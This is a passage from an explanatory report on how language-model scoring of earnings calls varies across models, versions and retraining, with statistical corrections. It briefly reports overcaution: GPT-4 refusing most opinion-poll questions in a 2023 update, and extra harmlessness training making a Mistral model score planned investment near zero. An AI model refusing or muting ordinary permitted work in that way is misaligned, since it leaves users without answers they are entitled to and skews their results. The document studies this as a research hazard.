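Changing only the model can change scores a great deal. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models from different developers score managers' answers to analysts on 1,946 calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. They chose cheap models of the kind published studies use, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Every model received the same prompts and ran at temperature zero.

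The table gives the average rank correlation between two models for each of the thirteen measures. A value of 1 means both models put the calls in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between calls on which the models agree.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Variation due to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
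| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52% |
| Uncertainty about the outlook | 0.64 | 21% |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 59% |
| Specificity, as an overall judgement | 0.54 | 42% |
| Clarity of managers' answers | 0.53 | 26% |
| Political risk | 0.52 | 48% |
| Corporate culture | 0.49 | 30% |
| Teamwork | 0.49 | 30% |
| Quality | 0.44 | 28% |
| Respect | 0.41 | 21% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% |
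| Specificity, by a counting rule | 0.23 | 4% |

The average correlation is 0.52. If the scores followed a bell curve, two models with that correlation would put about 68 of every 100 random pairs of calls in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. For sentiment, they would agree on the order of about 83 pairs.

Expectations about AI were not among the thirteen measures. The closest in subject are innovation, uncertainty about the outlook, and sentiment, which covers a firm's prospects as well as its results. Their correlations of 0.64 to 0.85 are a reasonable first guess at the correlation for an AI score, but they may be too high, because every call has a tone while many contain little or nothing about AI. In that respect, AI is more like political or climate risk, where a model first has to determine whether the topic comes up at all.

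For political risk, the models differed widely on that first decision. Anthropic's and Alibaba's models gave more than 99 percent of the calls a score of zero, while the other five gave 12 to 42 percent of them a nonzero score. Boustanifar and Mansouri left Anthropic's and Alibaba's models out of their results for this measure, so the correlation of 0.52 covers only the other five.

In one of their examples, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a November 2024 call. OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75, citing the tariffs. Alibaba's model scored it at zero, although its explanation also mentioned the tariffs. Boustanifar and Mansouri infer that the models apply different definitions of political risk. But the prompt lists tariffs as an example of political risk, so Alibaba's model may have failed to follow the prompt. A researcher studying AI should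 therefore check whether the models agree that a call contains an expectation about AI before comparing their scores.

Ambiguous statements by managers seem to explain little of the disagreement. The models disagreed more about calls with more forward-looking language, which is a concern for any measure of expectations, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in such language was associated with about 1.5 percent more disagreement. Calls the models disagreed about more also did not lead to more disagreement among analysts or investors. But that test is weak because it averages over all thirteen measures, including some, such as teamwork, that investors have little reason to trade on. Training cutoffs don't explain the disagreement either, since pairs of models with similar cutoffs agreed no more than other pairs.

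### Confidence scores and counting rules

Selecting scores by the models' reported confidence did not improve agreement between models. Each model reported its confidence in every score, but about 30 percent of these reports were exactly 0.80. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only calls on which both models in a pair reported at least their usual confidence, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Stricter cutoffs lowered it as far as 0.33.

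Part of this fall may come from the selection itself. For climate and political risk, the models were most confident about calls they scored zero, and calls with identical scores have no ranking to compare. But a model's confidence was also almost unrelated to how close its score was to the consensus, so it is a poor guide to which scores to trust. Rice and Guerrini's confidence scores were more useful at the extremes, but they were tied to the classification itself.

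Stricter rules did not help either. For the last measure in the table, the models had to count names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, then divide by the total number of words. This requires much less judgement than deciding how specific a manager is, yet the correlation was only 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the overall judgement.

The models made errors in both parts of the calculation. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The word totals the models reported or implied ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true totals, the correlation doubled to 0.47.

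This is compatible with the evidence that detailed instructions help. A rule about what belongs in a category gives the model information it lacks, but a rule about counting thousands of words requires a calculation it does badly. To measure how much of a call concerns AI, a researcher should have the model mark the relevant sentences, then use ordinary software to count them.

### When another model gives another result

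Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested whether the choice of model affects an economic finding. For each measure, they related each model's scores separately to the company's share return over two days around the call, keeping the firms, calls and controls the same.

Sentiment one standard deviation more positive was associated with a return 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points higher, whichever model scored the text. For uncertainty, the estimates ranged from −0.4 to −1.1 points, and all were statistically significant. For climate risk, they ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 points, and only the −0.4, from Alibaba's model, was significant. The sign also varied across models for the clarity of managers' answers and for both measures of specificity.

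No measure in the paper had a significantly positive effect with one model and a significantly negative effect with another. When the sign changed between models, at least one of the estimates was not significantly different from zero. These results are a little less alarming than the paper's warning that three researchers could find a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same construct.

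Selective reporting is a more realistic danger. If a measure had no real effect and the seven models' errors were independent, the chance that at least one result would be significant at the 5 percent level would be

1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30.

The models' scores are related, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above 5 percent. When a study reports only one model, readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried. The problem also arises outside earnings calls. *The signal is the ceiling* cites an analysis of fourteen published studies in which changing the model often changed the estimates and sometimes their statistical significance.

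Newer models agree more, at least in a small test. Boustanifar and Mansouri re-scored 250 of the calls with models that OpenAI and Google offered in September 2026:

| Measure | Correlation between the older models | Correlation between the newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clarity of managers' answers | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity, by a counting rule | 0.37 | 0.61 |

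The newer models improved most on the counting rule, where they were much better at estimating the length of a transcript. But the older OpenAI and Google models already agreed with each other more than most pairs did, so the test doesn't show how closely seven new models would agree. Many published results about AI also come from older or smaller models, including Liu's GPT-3.5 and Rice and Guerrini's GPT-4.1-mini. For those studies, the results from the seven cheap models are the better guide.

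### Ranking firms and measuring their optimism

Averaging the scores of several models reduces the disagreement, but helps more for some purposes than for others. Boustanifar and Mansouri divide the variation in scores into three parts. Averaged over the thirteen measures, 34.4 percent comes from the text, meaning differences between calls on which the models agree. Another 33.4 percent comes from the model, because some models give consistently higher scores than others. The remaining 32.2 percent comes from how particular models score particular calls, along with any variation between runs.

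A model that scores every call 0.2 too high still puts the calls in the right order. When the aim is to rank firms, only the remainder therefore counts as error, and averaging over n models divides it by n:

reliability for ranking = text / (text + remainder / n).

With one model this is 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2), or 0.52. With seven models it is 34.4 / (34.4 + 4.6), or 0.88. If the aim is to say how high the scores are, the differences between models count as error too:

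reliability for levels = text / (text + (model + remainder) / n).

With seven models this is 34.4 / (34.4 + 9.4), or 0.79.

| Number of models | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

These figures are for a measure with average shares. Boustanifar and Mansouri also calculate the reliability of each measure separately and then take the average. With seven models, this gives 0.84 for ranking and 0.72 for levels. These averages are lower because the least reliable measures pull them down.

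Suppose one model scores an insurer's optimism about AI at 0.3 and a retailer's at 0.5, while another model scores them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both models rate the retailer 0.2 more optimistic than the insurer, but the average score is 0.4 with the first model and 0.7 with the second. If a researcher calls every firm above 0.55 an optimist, neither firm counts as one using the first model's scores, and both do using the second's.

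With seven models, the reliability of scores for uncertainty about the outlook was 0.90 for ranking but only 0.65 for levels, because 62 percent of the variation in scores came from which model did the scoring. A study of AI expectations could easily have the same problem, since each model can apply words such as "moderate" and "substantial" differently.

Shares of firms or sentences are levels, so they could change with another model. One example is the St. Louis Fed's finding that 95 percent of productivity sentences involving AI describe productivity as rising. The Fed's comparison of these sentences with other productivity sentences is less likely to change, because the same model labelled both groups. The same is true of comparisons between years if one model labels every year.

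If each call is to be scored seven times, it is generally better to use seven models once each than one model seven times. Repeated runs of one model reduce only the variation between runs, which is already small for simple labels at temperature zero. They don't correct the model's tendency to score high or to score a particular call oddly. For rankings, it also helps to rescale each model's scores to the same average and spread before combining them, so that a model that uses more of the scale doesn't dominate the result.

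Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. For example, all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested favoured AI. If seven models each add 0.1 to the score of any firm that praises AI vaguely, their average will also be 0.1 too high for those firms, and the ranking will favour them. The formulas would count this shared error as a difference between texts, which would make the scores look more reliable.

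## When the model changes during the series

A researcher who scores 20 years of calls with one model can compare quarters even if the model scores everything too high, because every quarter's scores are too high by the same amount. But if an index adds new calls each quarter and the model behind it changes, the scores before and after the change are off by different amounts, and that difference looks just like a change in managers' beliefs.

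### Updates, retirements and upgrades

Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI offers many of its models there under both a dated name, such as "gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14", and a shorter, undated name. OpenAI can point the undated name at a new version, so a researcher who uses it may get a different model without changing any code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 under an undated name. When researchers repeated the test two months later, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

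A dated model name prevents silent switches only until the provider retires that version. Many of the models used to produce published scores are reaching retirement. The table combines the schedules in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from August 2026, and in the notice it published in November.

| Model | Scores that used it | Shutdown date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AI Economy Score | 23 October 2026 |
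| GPT-5 mini | Yu and colleagues' ratings of AI adoption | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rice and Guerrini's adoption measure | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Wu and colleagues' sentiment scores | 14 January 2027 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer appears on the November list of upcoming retirements. Its shutdown date was in the same month that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued Jha and colleagues' working paper. OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4.1 mini's retirement, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Researchers using the ChatGPT app had even less time, because OpenAI removed the model from the app in February but kept it in the API (OpenAI 2026).

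Other fields have the same problem. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that the provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3 percent on at least one that the provider had already shut down. Only 14 percent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so readers often can't tell which model produced a result. In medicine, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of the model it used.

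Researchers also upgrade by choice, because a newer model is cheaper or more accurate. This is the easiest change to handle, since the old model is usually still available and both can score the same calls. But the overall level of the scores can shift a lot. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* found that average scores differed by a factor of 3.6 across three recent models that applied the standard rubric for how exposed occupations are to AI.

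### How much a version can change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the best-known early demonstration that a model's answers can change between versions. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their test with 1,506 opinion-poll questions is the closest to scoring expectations, because the model had to choose one of several answers. GPT-3.5 answered almost all the questions both times, but 27 percent of its answers changed. Most of that change came from the update, because when the researchers ran each version twice, only 2.8 percent of the March version's answers and 7.0 percent of the June version's differed.

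GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the poll questions in March but only 22.1 percent in June, often replying that it had no personal opinions. A question about a manager's outlook is less likely to produce such refusals, but a researcher could easily miss them. If a new version gave no score for a fifth of the calls and the researcher counted those as zero, an average of 0.30 would fall to 0.24.

Even a trivial change in format can damage a series. In March, GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5 percent of the time. In June it did so only 0.5 percent of the time, mainly because it capitalised the first letter. Software that accepts only the exact format would have discarded nearly all of the June answers.

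A small change in the average can also hide many changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. A similar update might barely change a national index but change many firms' scores.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) describes a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) that ran the same labelling tasks over several months. Results from commercial models varied more from month to month than those from paid human coders, enough to affect statistical estimates. Results from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computer varied less than the coders' results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of coders, and different pools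 might also have disagreed. That objection weakens the comparison with people but not the comparison between Llama and the commercial models.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. Model changes don't explain all of these failures, because the other 13 studies had problems such as incomplete code or data.

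### Extra training and planned investment

Providers often update a model by training it further, for example to make it refuse harmful requests. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested whether such training can change an economic measure. They made four versions of a small open model from Mistral by training it further on examples of harmless answers, helpful answers, honest answers, or all three.

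Each set had only about 60 examples, and the researchers kept a quarter of them for testing. The examples were unrelated to reading company plans. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines.

All five models then scored the same earnings calls, held by S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2019, using the capital-spending question and the scale from −1 to 1 from *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version, and 0.001 for the version trained on all three sets. An economist who switched from the original to that last version midway through a series would have reported that companies had abandoned nearly all their planned increases in investment.

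The extra training also changed which firms scored high. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports correlations of only 0.015 to 0.071 between the original model's scores and those of the further-trained versions. Adding a constant to the new scores would therefore not have recovered the old ones.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that some ethical training improves predictions of capital spending and that too much makes the model overcautious. The original model's scores predicted spending two quarters ahead with a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.53 for the honest version. Scores from the version trained on all three sets had no statistically significant link to spending. But a coefficient can be larger just because the scores vary less. The equations explained 87.3 percent of the variation in spending whichever model supplied the scores, so it is hard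 to see the claimed improvement in prediction.

The lower scores may have come from the Mistral model getting worse at recognising good news, rather than from caution. After training on all three sets, its result on a separate sentiment test fell from 70 to 17 percent. The researchers found a similar drop towards zero in the scores for 500 calls when they trained four other models, including GPT-4o. Together, these results are good evidence that further training can change the score a model gives the same text. They don't show how much a typical commercial update changes it, because providers train on far more examples and test the result more widely.

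### Joining the old series to the new one

Suppose the old model gives one quarter's calls an average of 0.20 and the new model gives the same calls 0.30. If the researcher uses the old model up to that quarter and the new one afterwards, the index will rise by 0.10 even if no manager has become more optimistic. The AI Economy Score has a standard deviation of 0.022, so a rise of 0.10 would be more than four standard deviations.

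Scoring one quarter with both models reveals the gap, which the researcher can then subtract:

adjusted average = new model's average − (0.30 − 0.20).

If the next quarter averages 0.31 with the new model, the adjusted figure is 0.21. The index rises by 0.01 instead of 0.11.

Subtracting the gap between the two models' scores works for a national average as long as the gap stays the same from quarter to quarter. A single quarter can't show whether it does. If the old model's average is 0.20 and the new model's is 0.30, the new model may add 0.10 to every average, or it may multiply every average by 1.5. If it multiplies, a quarter that the old model would have scored at 0.40 gets 0.60. Subtracting 0.10 leaves 0.50, which is still 0.10 too high.

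The gap can also depend on what managers say. Suppose the new model scores vague praise of AI 0.20 higher than the old one, but scores precise statements the same. If half the calls contain only vague praise, the average gap is 0.10. If that share later grows to 80 percent, the gap grows to 0.16, and subtracting the original 0.10 leaves a false rise of 0.06.

The researcher should score several quarters from different parts of the series with both the old and new models, then check whether the gap between their scores is steady across quarters and industries. If it is, the researcher can safely subtract it from the averages. If it varies, the researcher should re-score the whole history with the new model.

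Studies of individual firms need re-scoring more often, because subtracting a constant can't correct the order of the firms. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, subtracting a constant would leave about half of the variation between providers' models. Two versions from one provider may differ less than models from different providers, but a researcher has to check whether they do.

Re-scoring is usually affordable, but it may replace drift with look-ahead bias, and it changes figures that other economists have already used. Statistical agencies have the second problem when they revise GDP, and they usually handle it by keeping each published edition available.

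Each splice adds an error that stays in every later quarter. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across calls, a random sample of 400 calls measures the average gap with a standard error of 0.3/√400, or 0.015. After five such splices, the combined standard error is 0.015 × √5, or 0.034, which is larger than the AI Economy Score's standard deviation. Running both models on all of a quarter's calls is an inexpensive way to reduce this error.

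### Ways to limit the damage

| Remedy | What it does | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored open-weight model | Scores new calls with the same model for years | Keep up with new products and terms |
| Dated commercial version | Prevents silent switches | Last beyond the provider's shutdown date |
| Fixed set of test texts | Detects a change and measures the gap | Prevent the change |
| Archived outputs | Preserve the old scores after the model is gone | Score new calls |

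An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. Researchers need to keep a copy and run it themselves, because hosted copies can also change or disappear. By July 2024, the hosting company Replicate had withdrawn two of the models in Ouyang and colleagues' study. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie also warn about services that pass each request to one of several hosts, because using an open model at temperature zero through such a service was not enough to make classifications reproducible.

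A field that kept the same models forever could also miss out on improvements. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) points out that newer models may be better suited to social science tasks.

OpenAI promises not to change dated model versions in ways that affect their output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Researchers can at least record which version they used. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) logs the version the API returned on each call, which would show whether the provider had switched the model behind an undated name.

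Rescoring the same few hundred passages before each quarterly release can reveal changes that the version number doesn't show. Because the texts are fixed, a shift in scores larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the model or the software around it. The set should include vague remarks, passages from calls in different years, and passages from firms that say nothing about AI. If people have also labeled the passages, the researcher can check whether the new version is more accurate.

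Archiving outputs is the simplest remedy and the most useful once a model is no longer available. A researcher who saved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer to every part of every transcript can still run a new model on the same texts and compare the answers. If only the quarterly averages were saved, the researcher can compare those but can't find which passages caused a difference. Rice and Guerrini have until 14 January to run GPT-4.1 mini and its successor side by side on new calls, and their 500 hand-labelled sentences would provide a further test.

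For a long-running index, it makes sense to score every call with both a stored open-weight model and the best current model, and to save all the outputs. If only the current model's series jumps when its version changes, the new version is the likely cause.

### When managers change their vocabulary

The words managers use for AI change even when the model stays the same. A firm that spoke of "big data" in 2015 might speak of "machine learning" in 2019 and "agents" in 2026. A keyword list from 2019 would miss some of the newer remarks.

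Suppose the share of firms that discuss AI doubles from 20 to 40 percent, but the list finds 90 percent of those firms at the start and only 60 percent at the end. The measured share rises from 18 to 24 percent, so a doubling looks like an increase of a third. The average score can change too. If the firms that use the newest terms are also the most optimistic, the list increasingly misses optimistic firms and the index falls.

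Adding new terms only from today creates a jump in the other direction. The researcher should search the whole history with the longer list and have the model discard false matches. Boyuan Li's method, which builds a new list from each year's calls, picks up new terms automatically. However, the scope of the search then changes every year, which may account for some of the measured change.

A researcher can estimate how much a keyword list misses by drawing random passages that contain none of its terms and having people or a current model check them for mentions of AI. Repeating this for several years shows whether the list is becoming outdated. Phrase counts like the St. Louis Fed's need this check as much as language-model scores do. Scoring whole transcripts removes the keyword problem if the model recognises the new terms.

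A stored model may not recognise AI products launched after its training ended. If its training ended in 2023, it may take a product launched in 2026 for ordinary software and answer "not stated". To test this, the researcher can replace the product's name with "an AI tool" in a sample of sentences and score both versions. If the model answers "not stated" much less often for the second version, it is missing expectations because it doesn't recognise the product's name.

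A better list can't correct some changes in meaning. "AI will make us more productive" probably referred to prediction software in 2017 and to a chatbot or an agent in 2026. An index of what managers expect from whatever they call AI should include both statements, but an index of expectations about generative AI should exclude the older one. The researcher has to choose between these indexes before building the series. Managers may also stop mentioning AI once it becomes ordinary, and credit the savings to "our claims platform". The index would then show fewer firms expecting gains from AI, even if they expected gains as large as before.

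## What scoring errors do to economic estimates, and how to correct them

An economist who has scored thousands of earnings calls usually wants to put the scores into an equation. Suppose the question is how much more a firm invests when its managers expect more from AI:

investment = a + b × belief + other causes.

The economist wants to know b but can't observe beliefs, and has to use the score instead. The score equals the belief plus a measurement error. This error can make the estimate of b too small or too large, or even give it the wrong sign, depending on how the errors relate to investment.

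### Random errors shrink the estimate

In a regression with one explanatory variable, the estimated slope is

slope = covariance(score, investment) / variance(score),

where the covariance measures how much the two move together. Random errors are unrelated to beliefs and to investment. They therefore leave the covariance unchanged, at b × variance(belief), but they spread the scores out, so

estimated slope = b × variance(belief) / [variance(belief) + variance(error)].

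The fraction that multiplies b is the score's reliability. Suppose b is 10, so that a firm whose managers are 0.1 more optimistic invests 1 percentage point more. If beliefs and errors both have a variance of 0.04, the estimate is 10 × 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or 5. Adding more firms doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to 5 rather than to the true value of 10.

In Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the reliability for ranking calls was 0.52 with one model and 0.88 with seven. If the models share no errors, a true slope of 10 would be estimated as 5.2 with one model and 8.8 with seven.

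The estimate shrinks further when an economist compares each firm with itself over time, because this removes lasting differences in belief between firms but not the scoring errors, which are new each quarter. If lasting differences make up three-quarters of the variance in beliefs, that variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01 while the error variance stays at 0.04, and the estimate falls to 10 × 0.01/0.05, or 2. This may partly explain why the link between AI talk and later AI staff nearly vanished when Boyuan Li compared firms with themselves. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the changes in talk would have to be almost pure noise to shrink the link that much.

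### When the errors follow the industry

Language models' errors are probably not random, because Trabelsi and colleagues found that the models lean towards AI, and the models may have learned about later events in training.

Suppose a model scores technology firms 0.2 too high and other firms correctly. Half of the firms are technology firms, and they invest 10 percentage points more than the rest for reasons unrelated to their managers' beliefs. Beliefs have a variance of 0.04, as before, and are the same on average in both groups. The model's error then adds 0.01 to the variance of the scores (0.2² × 0.25, because an even split has a variance of 0.25). It also adds 0.5 to the covariance (0.2 × 10 × 0.25). The estimated slope is therefore

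(0.04 × b + 0.5) / 0.05.

| True slope | Estimated slope |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 18 |
| 0 | 10 |
| −5 | 6 |

When the true slope is −5, optimistic managers invest less, perhaps because AI lets them get by with less equipment, but the economist would conclude that they invest more.

Comparing technology firms only with each other would solve the problem in this example, because all their scores are too high by the same amount. But the economist has to know that the errors depend on industry. If they depend instead on how vaguely managers speak or how much press coverage a firm gets, comparing firms within an industry won't remove them.

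The bias is simpler when the score is the outcome, for instance if the economist asks whether technology managers are more optimistic than others. Random errors then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Errors that vary with industry do bias it, and the model in the example would add 0.2 to the gap between the two groups. Ludwig and colleagues show that, in general, the bias equals the slope from a regression of the model's errors on the explanatory variable. Economists can't infer that slope from the model's overall accuracy.

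### Forecasting and measuring

Ludwig and colleagues separate two uses of language models that need different conditions. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to forecast something, as Jha and colleagues did when they used the AI Economy Score to forecast GDP. The score doesn't have to capture managers' beliefs, as long as the forecasts would work equally well on new texts. The test must therefore give the model no advantage from texts it saw in training. A test of GPT-4o on descriptions of bills in the US Congress didn't meet this condition. Given the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions, the model completed 344 word for word, so its success at predicting which bills passed is poor evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

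The condition is much stricter in an estimation problem, where the researcher wants a quantity such as b. Uncorrected labels are safe for every possible question only if the model gives each text the label a careful reader would give it. Even small errors can bias an estimate. If a model scores every technology firm 0.05 too high and every other firm 0.05 too low, a study of the gap between the two groups would be wrong by 0.10, however many calls it used.

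To see how much this matters, the researchers had five OpenAI models label news headlines from 2019 as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how a positive label related to the company's share return over the next ten days. The middle 90 percent of the estimates ran from −1.6 to 1.2. Some of this spread may come from the equation, which also includes the model's rating of how big the news was and lets the label's effect depend on that rating. The estimate for the label alone then describes news with a rating of zero, which may be rare. Even so, a researcher who had tried only one model and one prompt would not have known that the result depended on them.

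Economists want to know about managers' beliefs, so defining the construct as whatever GPT-4o outputs would not solve the problem of scoring error. The scores would have no error by definition, but the construct would change with every new model.

### Subtracting the model's errors

Ludwig and colleagues recommend hand-coding a small random sample and using it to estimate the bias. When the score is the outcome, this takes two regressions and a subtraction:

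corrected slope = slope from the model's scores − slope from the model's errors.

The researcher can calculate the errors only in the hand-coded sample, which has both human and model labels. If the model scores technology managers 0.25 higher than others, but overstates that gap by 0.20 in the hand-coded sample, the corrected gap is 0.05.

When the score is the explanatory variable, the errors affect both the covariance and the variance, so the researcher has to correct both:

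corrected slope = [covariance(score, investment) − covariance(error, investment)] / [variance(score) − excess variance].

In the technology example, where the true slope is 10, this gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.05 − 0.01) = 10. In practice, the 0.5 and the 0.01 are estimates from the hand-coded sample, so the confidence interval has to account for their uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method on the Congressional bills because trained annotators had already labelled the topic of every one. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, kept the human labels for only 250 of them, and checked how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the estimate from all 10,000 human labels. With GPT-5-nano's uncorrected labels, the interval contained that estimate 78 percent of the time in the median case and less than 39 percent in the worst twentieth of cases. After correction, the median was 93 percent,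 and few cases fell below 91 percent. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

In research on earnings calls, the correction can't remove a chief executive's exaggeration, because the coders record it too. The coders also have to label the same unit that appears in the equation. Rice and Guerrini's 500 labelled sentences could correct the share of sentences that describe AI use, but not the estimate of adopters' slower employment growth, which depends on which firms count as adopters. Correcting that estimate would require hand-coding whole calls over several quarters.

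### Related methods

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to averages, medians and several kinds of regression. The method calculates an estimate from the model's labels, then uses the hand-coded sample to estimate how far the model's errors have shifted it and correct for the shift. Its confidence intervals account for the uncertainty in this correction. The method doesn't assume that the model makes any particular kind of error.

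Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects the label of each text before the regression:

corrected label = predicted label + (hand label − predicted label) / probability of hand-coding.

The second term applies only to texts that people coded. The predicted label comes from a separate statistical model, trained on those texts to predict people's labels from the language model's.

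Dividing by the probability weights each error the coders find to account for similar errors in the texts they didn't read. In the earlier example, coders read 250 of 5,000 negative texts and 250 of 95,000 positive ones, so an error among the negative texts would count 20 times and one among the positive texts 380 times. The researcher has to know these probabilities, so the method doesn't work with passages someone picked because they looked interesting. The method is also designed for studies in which the label is the outcome, so it would suit a study of which firms are optimistic better than a study of whether optimistic firms invest more.

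Egami and colleagues also show that highly accurate labels can still produce misleading confidence intervals. In their simulation, labels that were 90 percent accurate produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

### How much 10,000 model labels are worth

Take an invented case. A model labels 10,000 sentences about AI and calls 95 percent of them positive. People then label another 500 sentences, drawn at random from the same calls, and the model labels these as well:

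| | People: positive | People: not positive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: positive | 84% | 11% | 95% |
| Model: not positive | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The model overstates the positive share by 11 − 1, or 10 points, so the corrected share is 95 − 10, or 85 percent. This equals the people's share only because the model's share is the same in both sets. If the model had labeled 96 percent of the 10,000 sentences positive, the corrected share would be 86 percent.

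The standard error comes from the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues:

√[variance(error)/500 + variance(model's label)/10,000].

The error is +1 for 11 percent of the sentences, −1 for 1 percent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.10², or 0.11. The variance of the model's labels is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The standard error is therefore about 1.5 percentage points. With the 500 hand labels alone, it would be √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or 1.6 points.

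So the model's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as hand-coding another 67 sentences. A million more model labels would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 sentences used to measure the errors. The uncorrected estimate of 95 percent has a standard error of only 0.2 points, but it is 10 points too high.

A better scorer would add much more. The table compares scorers on the same task, with 500 hand labels each time:

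| Scorer | Agreement with people | Standard error after correction | Hand labels needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (hand labels alone) | – | 1.6 points | 500 |
| Calls 95% positive at random | 81.5% | 1.9 points | 359 |
| The model above | 88% | 1.5 points | 567 |
| 2% false positives, 2% false negatives | 96% | 1.0 points | 1,375 |

Using the random scorer gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels, from the full correction down to almost nothing when the labels are uninformative. For the model that agrees with people on 88 percent of sentences, the best weight is about 0.65, which barely lowers the standard error further. Desai and colleagues also warn that correction methods tend to bring small improvements. Removing a bias of 10 points is a large improvement, but the hand labels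 alone would have removed it here too.

### A second model as an instrument

Hand-coding is slow, so some researchers would rather use another model's scores to correct the first. If two models score the same calls and their errors are independent, the only thing that makes their scores move together is the belief. The second score can then serve as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to the belief but not to the first score's error:

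slope = covariance(second score, investment) / covariance(second score, first score).

In the random-error example, the first covariance is 10 × 0.04, or 0.4, and the second is the variance of beliefs, 0.04. Dividing the first by the second gives 10, the true slope, whereas the ordinary regression gave 5.

Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, used this method to study wages. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18,796 work task descriptions for how much generative AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated about a fifth of them again. The estimated link between an occupation's score and its wages rose from 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone to 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument. Espinal Maya takes this rise as direct evidence that the errors are random and that the method corrects for them.

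The rise is weaker evidence than that, because the estimate would also go up if the models shared most of their errors. Suppose the error variance is 0.04 and the two models share 0.03 of it. The instrument then gives 10 × 0.04/0.07, or 5.7, which is above the ordinary regression's 5 but still far below the true 10. Shared errors that are related to the outcome do even more harm. If both models score technology firms 0.2 too high and make no other errors, the instrument gives 18, the same as the ordinary regression.

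Another coefficient in the wage equation casts doubt on the correction. It fell from 0.048 to 0.041 with the second model as the instrument, although it had been 0.234 with an instrument unrelated to language models.

On 114 tasks that three models rated, Haiku's and Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with GPT-4o-mini's scores were only 0.41 and 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that researchers should prefer two models from the same family. That advice seems backwards, because although a high correlation makes the estimate more precise, two models from one developer are also the most likely to share errors. Haiku and Sonnet may agree more because they share errors or because GPT-4o-mini is worse at this task, and the correlations can't show which. Ludwig and colleagues advise against pairing models at all, since different models learn from overlapping training data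 and so make related errors.

Executives' confidential survey answers could make a better instrument, because executives' mistakes in filling in a survey have little to do with how a model misreads a transcript. Survey answers could also help correct for exaggeration on calls, which hand-coding can't do. But the economist would need many firms with both scores and survey answers, because the link between the two has been weak so far.

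### Choosing the prompt that gives the wanted result

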